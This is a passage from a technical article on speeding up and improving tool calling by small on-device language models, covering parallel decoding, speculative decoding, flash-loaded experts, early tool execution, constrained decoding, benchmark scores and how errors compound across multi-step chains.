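In the request to Ana, one stream would write `send_message`, another the phone number, and a third the text of the message. The message is the longest, so the whole call would take as long as the message takes to write. On average, the longest stream had between a fifth and a quarter as many tokens as an ordinary call.

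The method uses arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decoding. Once the processor has fetched the weights for one stream, it can apply them to seven streams in little extra time. On an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, the method made calls 3.1 to 4.5 times as fast for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights took a median of 61 milliseconds per call.

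Average accuracy over five benchmarks also rose, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points depending on the model. Most of the gain came from Mobile Actions, a test of seven phone operations that Google released with its small function-calling model, FunctionGemma. But on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.9%.

Shi and colleagues also compared their smallest model with FunctionGemma on Mobile Actions:

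| | SimpleTool, 0.5 billion parameters | FunctionGemma, 0.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without training on the benchmark | 69.3% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after training on it | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Median time per call, RTX 4090 | 51.0 ms | 61.1 ms |
| Slowest tenth of calls, RTX 4090 | 74.5 ms or more | 139.5 ms or more |

The 1.2-point difference after training amounts to about 15 of the 1,283 test requests, which could easily be chance. The times come from the desktop card running vLLM, which is server software. On a phone, where memory bandwidth is much lower, FunctionGemma would benefit from fetching about half as many weights per pass. A phone also has less spare computing capacity for the extra streams. Shi and colleagues list phones as future work, so it is unknown how much of the speedup would remain there.

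Parallel streams can also produce arguments that do not fit together, because each stream is generated without access to the others' output. For example, a line number makes sense only for a particular file. Putting dependent arguments into one stream fixes this but gives up some of the speed. Functions with more than six arguments also need arguments to share a stream, but they accounted for less than 5% of the calls in the benchmarks.

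### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses the same idle capacity and works for any text. A small, fast drafter model proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token.

Suppose the main model has written `find_contact(` and the drafter proposes the three tokens `name`, `="` and `Ben`. The main model agrees with the first two and replaces the third with `Ana`. That makes three tokens from one pass. If an ordinary pass takes 50 milliseconds, a checking pass 55, and each proposal 5, the times are:

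```
ordinary decoding:     3 passes × 50 ms                     = 150 ms
speculative decoding:  3 proposals × 5 ms + 1 pass × 55 ms  =  70 ms
```

If the first proposal is wrong, the same 70 milliseconds yield only one token, and ordinary decoding would have been faster. With these numbers, drafting saves time only if each proposal has more than about a 30% chance of being right. Wrong proposals slow decoding without reducing accuracy, since the main model determines every token.

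A separate drafter needs its own memory and must also read the prompt. Multi-token prediction avoids this by attaching the drafter to the main model's last layers. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes how Google added such a drafter to a model already on people's phones. Google left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the drafter, which reads the main model's KV cache instead of building its own. This saves up to 130 megabytes compared with a separate drafter.

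Google has rolled the method out to the Pixel 9 and 10 series. When the phones summarise notifications or proofread messages, the drafter gets nearly two tokens right per pass on average, so each pass yields nearly three. The output is the same as the model would have written alone. Cohen and Ramanovich report speedups of 50% or more on the Pixel 9, depending on the task.

Google says drafting speeds up Gemma 4 by up to 2.2 times on phone GPUs and 1.5 times on phone CPUs. Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* gives a larger figure of 3 times, which is not specific to phones. If decode in the eight-step example became 2.2 times as fast, the chain would take 20 seconds instead of 33. Drafting can also slow generation, as in the calculation above. Google warns that it may make E2B slightly slower on a CPU for free-form text, and recommends it there for more predictable jobs such as summaries and code.

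None of these phone measurements involved tool calls, but speculative decoding should suit them because much of their text is predictable. When Shi and colleagues added it to their SimpleTool models, the main model accepted more than 93% of the proposed tokens.

Guessing many tokens ahead is less worthwhile on a phone than on a server, where checking a few more tokens takes almost no extra time. *Lever* reports that on a OnePlus 12, doubling the number of proposals from 16 to 32 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's checking time from 828 to 1,255 milliseconds.

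Diffusion language models start with a block of blank tokens, often 32, and fill in several at a time over repeated passes, revising uncertain tokens as the rest of the block is filled in. Each pass works on many tokens at once, which suits a phone's NPU. Wang, Sun and Ren (2026), in *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, ran LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on three OnePlus phones. On the Ace5 Pro, it took about 16 seconds to generate a 128-token answer to a maths question. They report that it was up to 3.9 times as fast as Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model of the same size, but slower than Llama on the older OnePlus 12.

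Llama, the ordinary model in this comparison, seems to have been slow. If the ratio of 3.9 applies to the 16-second run, Llama needed about a minute, or 2 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured 13 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on a newer phone's CPU, a speed that would produce 128 tokens in 10 seconds. With both models on the NPU, LLaDA answered 43.5% of 200 school maths questions correctly and Llama 31%, but Llama led by 60% to 49.5% on a test of common sense. The tests did not include tool calls, many of which are too short to fill one block.

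### A larger model without more memory

A mixture-of-experts model speeds up decode by dividing most of its weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few of them at a time. But it usually picks new experts for every token, so all of them have to be in memory. A phone does not have enough free memory for a model with 20 billion parameters.

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, announced in June 2026, keeps all of its 20 billion parameters in flash storage. A small part of the model reads the prompt and selects a fixed set of experts. The device loads these into memory and joins them to a large group of weights that the model always uses. The result works like an ordinary model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, depending on the feature that calls it. Apple's voices and dictation use 1 billion parameters. The design builds on a technique Apple's researchers described in *Instruction-Following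 Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025).

The model chooses experts once per prompt because flash limits how quickly they can be loaded. Suppose a request needs 1 gigabyte of experts that are not yet in memory. At 5 gigabytes per second, loading them takes 0.2 seconds, which is a short delay if it happens once per prompt. If the model needed a different gigabyte for every token, it could write at most 5 tokens per second, however fast the processor was. The shared weights also shorten the wait because they never need reloading.

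*Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) gives an example of what happens when the choice is made per token. It describes running an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, from the storage of an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The app's memory use peaked at 1.9 to 2.7 gibibytes, although the model's files take up 20 gigabytes. But the model wrote only 2 to 3 tokens per second, and 512-token answers took between four and a half and just over five minutes.

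Keeping recently used experts in memory had a limited benefit. Each token uses 8 experts in each of 40 layers, or 320 in total, while a cache of 512 mebibytes holds 303 experts. By the time the next token reaches the same layer, the model has used at least 312 other experts, so a cache that discards the least recently used expert has already dropped every one it could have reused. In recorded runs, a cache of 576 mebibytes supplied 39% of the requested experts. Perfect knowledge of future requests would have raised that only to 57%.

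Shams's software could be faster. It reads the prompt one token at a time, so the 2,000 tokens at the start of the example chain would take more than ten minutes. Each token needs up to 540 mebibytes of experts, so flash at 5 gigabytes per second would allow about 9 tokens per second without any reuse. That is still much slower than a small model that fits in memory.

Apple's design may be weaker in tool-call chains, because the best experts for understanding a request may not be the best for reading a calendar or drafting a message a few steps later. Apple says the model periodically reselects its experts while it generates text, but doesn't say how often or how long each change takes. The quality results in Apple's announcement cover this model's voices and dictation, not tool calls.

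Speculative decoding is another way to run a model from flash, because the main model reads its weights only once for several tokens. *Lever* keeps a small drafter in memory and the main model in flash. In its tests on the OnePlus 12, Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary decoding took 1.08 seconds per token, 91% of which was spent reading from flash. The drafter proposes a tree of possible continuations, and the system adds a branch only if the tokens it is likely to gain are worth the extra time to check. Partway through the check, it drops branches that look unlikely to be accepted.

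Across three phones and four models, this made decoding 2.93 times as fast on average. The two 8-billion-parameter models still decoded at only roughly 1.5 to 3 tokens per second on the OnePlus 12. At that speed, the 480 output tokens of the eight-step chain would take about three to five minutes.

### Tools that run while something else happens

If a request needs three independent web searches, the model can write all three calls in one pass and the harness can run them at the same time. The searches then take only as long as the slowest one. If each takes 1.2 seconds, the total search time drops from 3.6 to 1.2 seconds, and the chain also needs fewer passes through the model. This does not help when each call depends on the result of the one before it, as in the request to Ana.

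A voice assistant can start even earlier, while the user is still speaking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. Speech recognition runs on the phone's CPU and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model runs on its NPU, while searches go to a remote service.

As the words come in, a set of rules checks them for requests that will need a web search. It runs after the first six words, again after every five more, and whenever the user pauses for 0.3 seconds. The rules split the sentence at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "then", so one sentence can start several searches in parallel. In one example, the user asks for the weather in Boston, then for nearby restaurants, then for the yen exchange rate. The second search is only "nearby restaurants", which loses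 the location if the user meant restaurants in Boston.

The harness stores the results in a cache, separate from the model's KV cache. When the user stops speaking, it adds the results that have arrived to the prompt along with the transcript, and the model can often answer at once. If the model still issues a search call, the harness first checks the cache for a matching result and runs the search only if there is none. Jung and colleagues call this check the verified fallback. It matters because the model still made calls in 13% of cases, and in 7% it searched for information that was already in its prompt.

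They tested the parts separately on 100 requests in synthetic speech, measuring the time from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the answer:

| Version | Median | Mean | Wasted searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early searches | 5.79 s | 6.69 s | 0 |
| Early searches, results never used | 6.03 s | 6.42 s | 47 |
| Verified fallback only | 6.05 s | 6.53 s | 38 |
| Results placed in the prompt | 5.72 s | 6.17 s | 6 |
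| Results in the prompt and verified fallback | 4.60 s | 5.99 s | 5 |

The full system cut the median wait by 1.2 seconds, but the mean by only 0.7. These differences are uncertain, because the version in the second row never used its early results, yet its mean was 0.27 seconds lower than with no early searches. This may be chance, or the search service may have answered a repeated query faster. The benefit is clearer for the slowest requests. For one 15-second question that needed about 10 seconds of searching, the wait fell from 17 seconds to 8.

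The F1 score for tool requests also rose, from 44.8% to 60.6%. Jung and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps the small model. Part of the gain may simply come from the scoring, because they counted a search as successful if the answer used its result. A search triggered by the rules could therefore count as a success even when the model would have failed to request it.

A wasted search is one whose result the answer did not need. The full system made only 5 in the main test, but that test included fewer corrections than people usually make. On 24 further requests with corrections, retractions or changes of topic, the system started 21 early searches, and all of them were wasted. Each wasted search uses battery and network traffic, and sends a remote company something the user may have decided not to ask.

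Given three quarters of the words, the phone's language model chose searches with an F1 score of 51.9%, compared with about 37% for the rules. But using the model for these predictions would add competition for the NPU, and it would probably finish too late to save any time.

Jung and colleagues restricted early calls to read tools because the harness can discard the result of a wrong guess. Suppose a user says "Text Ana that I'll be late, no, wait, text Ben." An assistant that guessed after the first half would already have sent the wrong message, and no cache check could unsend it. Deleting a wrongly set alarm is easier, but the harness would have to detect the mistake and know how to undo it. The label "read tool" also has to be accurate, because some mail programs mark a message as read when software opens it, and some services charge for each query.

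A harness can still prepare a write tool early if it stops before the action. It could look up Ana's number and draft the text while the user is speaking, then replace both after the correction and wait for the user to confirm before sending.

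## How accurately small models make a single tool call

Asking the user to confirm each message helps only if most of the drafts are right, because correcting half of them would take longer than typing all the messages by hand. A model has to make several decisions to get one call right. The table shows a typical failure for each decision, using the request "Tell Ana I'll be late."

| Decision | Typical failure |
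|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool at all | The contacts hold no Ana, and the model messages Anna instead of asking |
| Which tool | The model creates a calendar event instead of sending a message |
| Which arguments | The calendar search lacks a start time and returns last week's meeting |
| Which values | The message goes to a different Ana |
| What format | The model writes "Sure, I'll do that" before the call, and the harness cannot parse it |

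The probability of a correct call is the product of the probabilities of these decisions, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones were right:

```
P(correct call) = P(call or not) × P(tool) × P(arguments) × P(values) × P(format)
```

If a tool call takes five independent decisions, a model that gets each one right 97% of the time makes a correct call about 86% of the time. Many benchmarks test only some of these decisions, so their scores can overstate how reliable a model would be on a phone.

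### Format errors in untuned models

In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) left the models little to decide except the format. Each of the 100 prompts names the tool, gives every argument's value, and asks for only an object in JSON, the text format most tool calls use. There are 20 prompts for each of five mock tools. Five untuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered every prompt twice on a computer's CPU, once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and once with sampling, which picks at random from the more probable ones.

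| Model | Correct calls, greedy | Correct calls, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72% | 32% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Even these scores depend on a clean-up script that deletes code-block markers and keeps only the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one. Only 5 of the 1,000 raw responses were valid JSON.

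Shahriar and Mastoi attribute 89% of the failures to the format stage, but the counts in their results table work out to 94% (688 of 732). Most of these format failures come from the three models that almost never produced a usable object. For the two Qwen models, format failures make up 75% of the total. Scoring stops at the first error, so some badly formatted responses may also have contained wrong values.

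With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-1.5B got every calculation, email and to-do call right but failed all 20 weather calls. Shahriar and Mastoi read the saved responses and concluded that the model could copy the values but wrote them in a format the script could not parse. The 20 prompts share a template and differ only in details such as the place. If the most probable reply to that template starts in the wrong format, greedy decoding will probably produce it every time. Sampling sometimes picks less probable tokens, and with it the model got 14 of the 20 right. However, sampling lowered the smaller Qwen model's overall accuracy by 40 percentage points.

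These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results do not represent the state of the art. Four of the five are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. TinyLlama, the only chat model, ran without its chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation, so the harness does not have to repair them afterwards. It works as follows:

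1. The harness turns the tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid call.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The harness works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid call, and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the call is complete.

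In this example, the model is about to write the first tool name for the request about Ana. The probabilities are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity.

| Possible next token | Model's probability | Valid? | Probability after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sure` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `find_events` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `search_calendar` | 0.10 | No such tool | 0 |
| `find_contact` | 0.08 | Yes | 0.20 |
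| `send_message` | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |

The constraint leads the model to make the right call instead of writing a chatty sentence, which would otherwise have been its most probable response. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, the harness can insert that text instead of having the model generate it, much as SimpleTool skips the predictable parts of a call.

Constraining the model's output with a grammar still allows a well-formed call with a wrong value. A stricter grammar could allow only phone numbers from the user's contacts, which would catch most mistyped digits, but a message meant for Ana Duarte could still go to another Ana in the contacts.

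### Knowing when not to call

Errors of this kind were common in a home automation test. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 116 requests, giving them a list of every device in a real home or office. In 39 of the requests, the user asked for a device that the building didn't have. The right answer to these was an empty list, and the prompt prohibited substituting another device. The models ran with 4-bit weights on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory.

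| Model | Correct on 77 possible requests | Acted on 39 impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60 | 34 |

The 0.8-billion-parameter model returned an empty list every time, so it scored 100% on the requests it should have refused. The 4-billion-parameter model returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 requests that could be carried out, but got 20 of the other 21 right. A single accuracy score doesn't show these differences. Qwen3.5 2B scores 62% overall and Gemma 4 E2B 56%, but both would regularly switch on the wrong device.

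Across all the models tested, the impossible requests led to 70 device commands, of which 53 (76%) named a device that existed in the building. A grammar that allows only existing devices would have accepted all 53. For the other 17, it would have forced the model to pick an existing device, unless the grammar also allowed an empty list.

Larger models did much better. Gemma 4 E4B answered 82% of all 116 requests correctly, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 answered 96%, close to the 99% of Claude Sonnet 5, a large remote model. The comparison between the Gemma and Qwen families is less certain, because Google trained the Gemma models to tolerate 4-bit weights, while the Qwen models were converted to 4-bit after training. The prompts were unusually long, averaging about 28,000 tokens, so a model might do better in a home with fewer devices, where the prompt would be shorter.

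### Choosing among many tools

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* is the most widely used test of tool calls. Its "simple" questions offer the model one function, and its "multiple" questions offer several, only one of which is right. "Parallel" questions require more than one call. Users of the benchmark contributed the functions and requests in the "live" half of these questions, and its makers wrote the "non-live" half.

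Having to choose between tools seems to make the live questions harder. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 4B answered 90% of the live simple questions correctly and 82% of the live multiple ones. Qwen3 0.6B scored 66% and 52%. The two sets contain different requests, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of tools. On the non-live questions, neither model did worse when it had to choose.

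Real assistants may offer far more tools. In *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, Caldeira (2026) gave five local models a catalogue of 443 tools with every request, and reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with a short list can beat a 70-billion-parameter model with the full catalogue. Caldeira attributes this to the model having to search the long catalogue and write the call in the same pass, although ordinary software could do the searching.

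A catalogue of that size would also take too long to process on a phone. If each schema used about 175 tokens, like the shortened ones in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 443 tools would take up about 78,000 tokens. Processing them at 500 tokens per second would take more than two and a half minutes, and the KV cache of a model like Qwen3-4B would need over 10 gibibytes.

Tool retrieval shortens the list before the model sees it. In a common version, the harness converts each tool's description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the harness converts it in the same way and gives the model only the tools with the closest vectors. The probability of choosing the right tool then becomes:

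```
P(right tool) = P(right tool is on the short list) × P(model picks it from the list)
```

If retrieval includes the right tool in its shortlist 95% of the time and the model then picks it 90% of the time, the model picks the right tool about 86% of the time overall. Retrieval therefore helps if the model would have picked correctly from the full catalogue only 60% of the time, but it hurts if the catalogue has ten tools and the model already picks correctly 90% of the time.

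Retrieval can miss tools that a request needs but does not mention. "Tell Ana I will be late for our next meeting" resembles the descriptions of a message tool and a calendar tool, but nothing in it suggests the contact search needed to look up Ana. The harness could search for tools again after each step or always include a few basic ones. Changing the tool list with every request also changes the start of the prompt, so the model has to process the schemas again instead of reusing the cache. For five schemas at 500 tokens per second, that adds just under 2 seconds.

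Similar tools are harder to deal with. A model could tell Ana by text message, email or a reply in a group chat, and retrieval would probably shortlist all three tools because their descriptions are similar. Shahriar and Mastoi cite Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's earlier finding that adding tools with related meanings can affect how well a model calls functions. Clearer descriptions help, and a developer can sometimes merge near-duplicates into one tool that takes the channel as an argument.

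### Training a very small model for a few tools

A model that uses only a few tools can learn them in training. Google released FunctionGemma in December 2025 as a starting point for such training (*FunctionGemma*, 2025). Fine-tuning it on Google's Mobile Actions data raised its accuracy from 58% to 85%, as noted in the earlier comparison with SimpleTool.

FunctionGemma's small size makes calls fast. According to Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma model card*, the fine-tuned model prefills 1,718 tokens per second and decodes 126 on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, so a 512-token prompt and a 32-token call would take a little over half a second. Without fine-tuning, FunctionGemma is weak at general tool use, scoring 62% on the simple questions of the BFCL and 26% on the live multiple ones.

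*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) tests whether FunctionGemma can learn 15 more functions, including phone calls, text messages, screenshots and screen brightness. A larger model wrote about 9,500 example conversations, and a script checked that each call used an existing function and arguments of the right type. The paper compares the base model, Google's fine-tuned version, a version trained on the new examples, and a version trained on both the new examples and Google's. The table gives the share of test requests for which the functions, arguments and values all matched the expected call exactly.

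| Version of FunctionGemma | 15 new functions | Google's 7 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Trained on Google's examples | 17.2% | 90.3% |
| Trained on the new examples | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Trained on both | 76.5% | 82.3% |

The 90.3% for Google's version is higher than the 85% on Google's own card, perhaps because of differences in scoring.

Training on one set of functions did not help much with the other. Google's version did worse than the base model on the new functions, although the prompt included their schemas. It had probably memorized the function names it was trained on and relied less on the schemas, as the flashlight results suggest. Google's examples call the function for switching the flashlight off `turn_off_flashlight`, while the new set calls it `turnOff_light`. The base model got every flashlight request right, and Google's version got 29% right.

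Training on the new examples alone caused no forgetting relative to the base model, which scored slightly lower on Google's functions. The version trained on both sets kept most of the gains of Google's specialist but scored 8 points below it. It lost the most on requests to show a map, where accuracy fell from 74% to 63%.

Function masking is one way to stop a model from memorising tool and argument names. The developer ajvikram used it to train a 2-billion-parameter model in *Toolcall-2B*. A script replaced the names with meaningless ones in both the schema and the call, so the model had to rely on the descriptions.

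The 76.5% in the table partly reflects strict scoring. Both versions trained on the new examples scored zero on phone calls and emails because they left out an optional setting, such as whether to dial at once or only open the dial pad. Software could fill in a safe default. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee rescored the responses to allow such omissions, the version trained on the new examples reached 100%.

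That score is too generous. The new rule lets a model drop any optional argument, and the schema lists the text of a message as optional, so a blank message to the right person would count as a success. Under the strict scoring, the model got only 30% of the text-message requests right, and some of the failures were long messages it had shortened. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training examples, so they are probably easier than real users' requests.

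The paper's demo app was also far slower than Google's figures suggest. On a Pixel 8 Pro, one request took about 13 seconds, including 9 for the pass that wrote the call and 2 for running the tool. The phone is older than the S25 Ultra, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The app's software or a longer prompt may have contributed.

Cactus' *Needle 2*, an even smaller tool-calling model, has 45 million parameters and fits in a 14-megabyte file. Cactus says the model beats FunctionGemma on some tool-call and phone-control tests and loses to it on others, and that it decodes 300 to 700 tokens per second on phones costing less than $200.

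### Reasoning before the call

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Taheri and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on an older version of the BFCL with this feature on and off:

| Model | Non-live, off | Non-live, on | Live simple, off | Live simple, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.3% | 76.4% | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.8% | 82.8% | 66.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9% | 94.1% | 78.6% | 90.3% |
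| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 73.6% | 87.9% |

Reasoning raised every model's score on the live questions by 9 to 16 percentage points. On the non-live questions, where the larger models had little room to improve, it made a big difference only to the smallest.

Reasoning also reduced the smallest model's loss from quantisation. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3 0.6B fell from 62% to 17% on the non-live questions without reasoning, but only from 76% to 69% with it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters lost about a point or less with or without reasoning. Gemma 3 4B, which has no reasoning mode, lost only 0.1 to 2.5 points in the three categories where its 4-bit version has results. The paper reports much larger losses for models without a reasoning mode, including a fall from 82% to 60% for Gemma 3 4B, but Gemma's 4-bit average counts the parallel questions, which have no result, as zero.

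The wording of the prompt mattered too. Qwen3 4B answered 75% of the non-live simple questions correctly with its built-in format for tool calls. It reached 96% when the prompt listed the tools in ordinary instructions, asked for JSON, and told the model to copy the format of any example values. If a schema gives "City, Country" as an example, the model must answer "Paris, France" rather than "Paris". Taheri and colleagues found the hint about copying formats by testing on the benchmark itself, so it may help less with other tools. But the same problem would occur on a phone whenever a tool expects dates or phone numbers in a particular format.

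Taheri and colleagues do not report how many tokens the reasoning took. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) found that the newer 4- and 9-billion-parameter models each wrote more than 200 million tokens to complete its general set of tests with reasoning on. This shows that the models can be wordy, but most of the test questions are much harder than choosing a calendar function.

The time that reasoning adds depends heavily on the device's speed. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each call in the eight-step example, it generates 1,600 more output tokens. At 20 tokens per second, these take 80 seconds, and the chain takes 113 seconds instead of 33. At ten times the speed, the chain takes 12 seconds instead of 4. Reasoning can therefore be a practical way to improve accuracy on a fast device, even when it would make a slow one unusable. On a slow device, the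 harness could reserve reasoning for write tools or for requests that match several tools.

### Current benchmark scores

The BFCL's fourth version adds long conversations, web search and memory tasks to the single-call questions. The scores below come mostly from the models' developers, who used different settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes only overall scores for its 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. CloudSurf Software's *CloudSurf-4B-FC* compares Gemma 4 E4B with a version fine-tuned for tool use, and Le Fil IA's *BotPsy* (2026) describes similar fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

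| Model | Non-live single calls | Live single calls | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | – | – | 23.4 | Le Fil IA |
| BotPsy 0.8B (fine-tuned from the above) | – | – | 44.0 | Le Fil IA |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 60.1 | 71.1 | 33.9 | ajvikram |
| Toolcall-2B (fine-tuned from the above) | 83.3 | 74.3 | 36.4 | ajvikram |
| Qwen3.5 4B | – | – | 50.3 | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 84.3 | 74.0 | 34.8 | CloudSurf Software |
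| CloudSurf-4B-FC (fine-tuned from the above) | 87.2 | 79.8 | 55.7 | CloudSurf Software |
| Qwen3.5 9B | – | – | 66.1 | Qwen |

Small models are improving quickly. In Qwen's own comparison, Qwen3.5 4B narrowly beat an earlier 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 49.7. Newer models are now available, including LFM3-1.7B. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that it outperforms the company's earlier 2.6-billion-parameter model.

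Fine-tuning for tool use can also make a model more likely to call a tool when none of the available ones fits. Toolcall-2B correctly made no call in 72.5% of these cases, down from 77.9% before fine-tuning. CloudSurf's model fell from 84.4% to 80.6%. ajvikram tried adding more examples of refusal, which recovered part of the loss but lowered scores in other categories by more than it gained.

Some of the differences in score come from the harness rather than the model. Gemma 4 E4B sometimes adds a stray marker that closes a tool call. When CloudSurf Software removed these markers before scoring, the untuned model's overall score rose from 34.8 to 39.4.

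The overall score is a poor guide to how accurately a model makes single calls. CloudSurf's figures for both models fit a formula in which live calls, non-live calls and refusals each make up 10% of the score, long conversations 30%, and web search and memory 40%. Gemma 4 E4B gets 84% of non-live and 74% of live single calls right, but its overall score is low because it completes only 19% of the long conversations.

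## Why errors multiply along a chain and what speed can repair

Long conversations are harder than single calls partly because small error rates multiply. If every step of a chain has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability:

```
P(chain) = p^n
```

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
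|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 |

The last column shows how many steps a model can take before its chance of completing them all without error falls to 50%. The formula, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. Improvements in accuracy add the most steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 90% adds about four steps, while going from 95% to 99% adds 55.

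Liquid AI's desktop demonstration offers a rough test of the formula p^n. On a laptop, its 24-billion-parameter model chose the right tool for 80 of 100 single-step requests, but finished only 13 of 50 chains of three to six steps. If the chain lengths were evenly spread, the formula would predict that 38% of chains finish, but the company reports 26%. With 50 chains, some of the gap could be chance. But the 80% measures only the choice of tool, and to finish a chain the model must also supply the right arguments and carry data from one step to the next. Most of the wrong choices were closely related tools, such as one that lists files when the user wanted to delete them.

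### Why real chains depart from the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant along a chain. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all the models except the two with 4 billion parameters got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, the workstation-sized Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

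To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and using a larger model did not prevent it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped, although a fixed cut-off suits this task unusually well because only the latest total matters. Asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results because rechecking used up context and introduced new errors.

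An error in a tool-call chain can also do damage in a simpler way, by becoming the next step's input. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, using tools that return numbers, where an odd or even result determines which tool comes next. In six-step chains, Llama 3.1 8B, running on a remote service, made 57% of its calls correctly when the history contained only correct calls, but 18% when it contained the model's own earlier calls.

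Most of that drop comes from the wrong number itself. After one wrong call, the model no longer has the values the answer key expects, so none of the 869 later calls in such chains counted as correct. The researchers then rescored each later call by whether it was correct given the number the model had. By that measure, an earlier error reduced Llama's accuracy by only about 15%, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and a weaker 7-billion-parameter model's by 32%. A model that has found the wrong Ana may therefore handle the rest of the request correctly, so catching the mistake at once can save the whole chain.

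Some chains do better than p^n predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 server-hosted models through chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks using simulated web services. Multiplying the subtask success rates predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. Both figures exclude two groups of tasks in which no model passed most of the long chains. gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for a workstation, averaged 88% on subtasks, which would predict success on about 8% of the longest chains. It completed 56%, even with the two excluded groups counted.

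The grading accounts for part of this, because a chain could pass despite an early mistake that didn't affect the result. Errors also cluster in some chains. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of all chains and 90% of steps right in the other half. It averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step chains, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent.

A review of agent failures, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless concludes that success falls faster as chains get longer than a constant error rate implies, because agents seldom detect and undo early mistakes. Which pattern appears depends largely on how many of the steps the result needs. In a search for a restaurant, one wasted query does little harm, so p^n underestimates the chance of success. In the request to Ana, each call needs the previous result, so p^n is a better estimate.

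### What a fast model gains from retries

A harness that can recognise a wrong result can ask the model to try again. If the check is perfect and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

```
P(step) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.8, a step allowed up to three tries succeeds 99.2% of the time, which raises the success rate of a ten-step chain from 11% to 92%. Retrying adds few calls because most steps succeed on the first try. A step takes 1.24 tries on average, so the whole chain averages at most about 12 calls.

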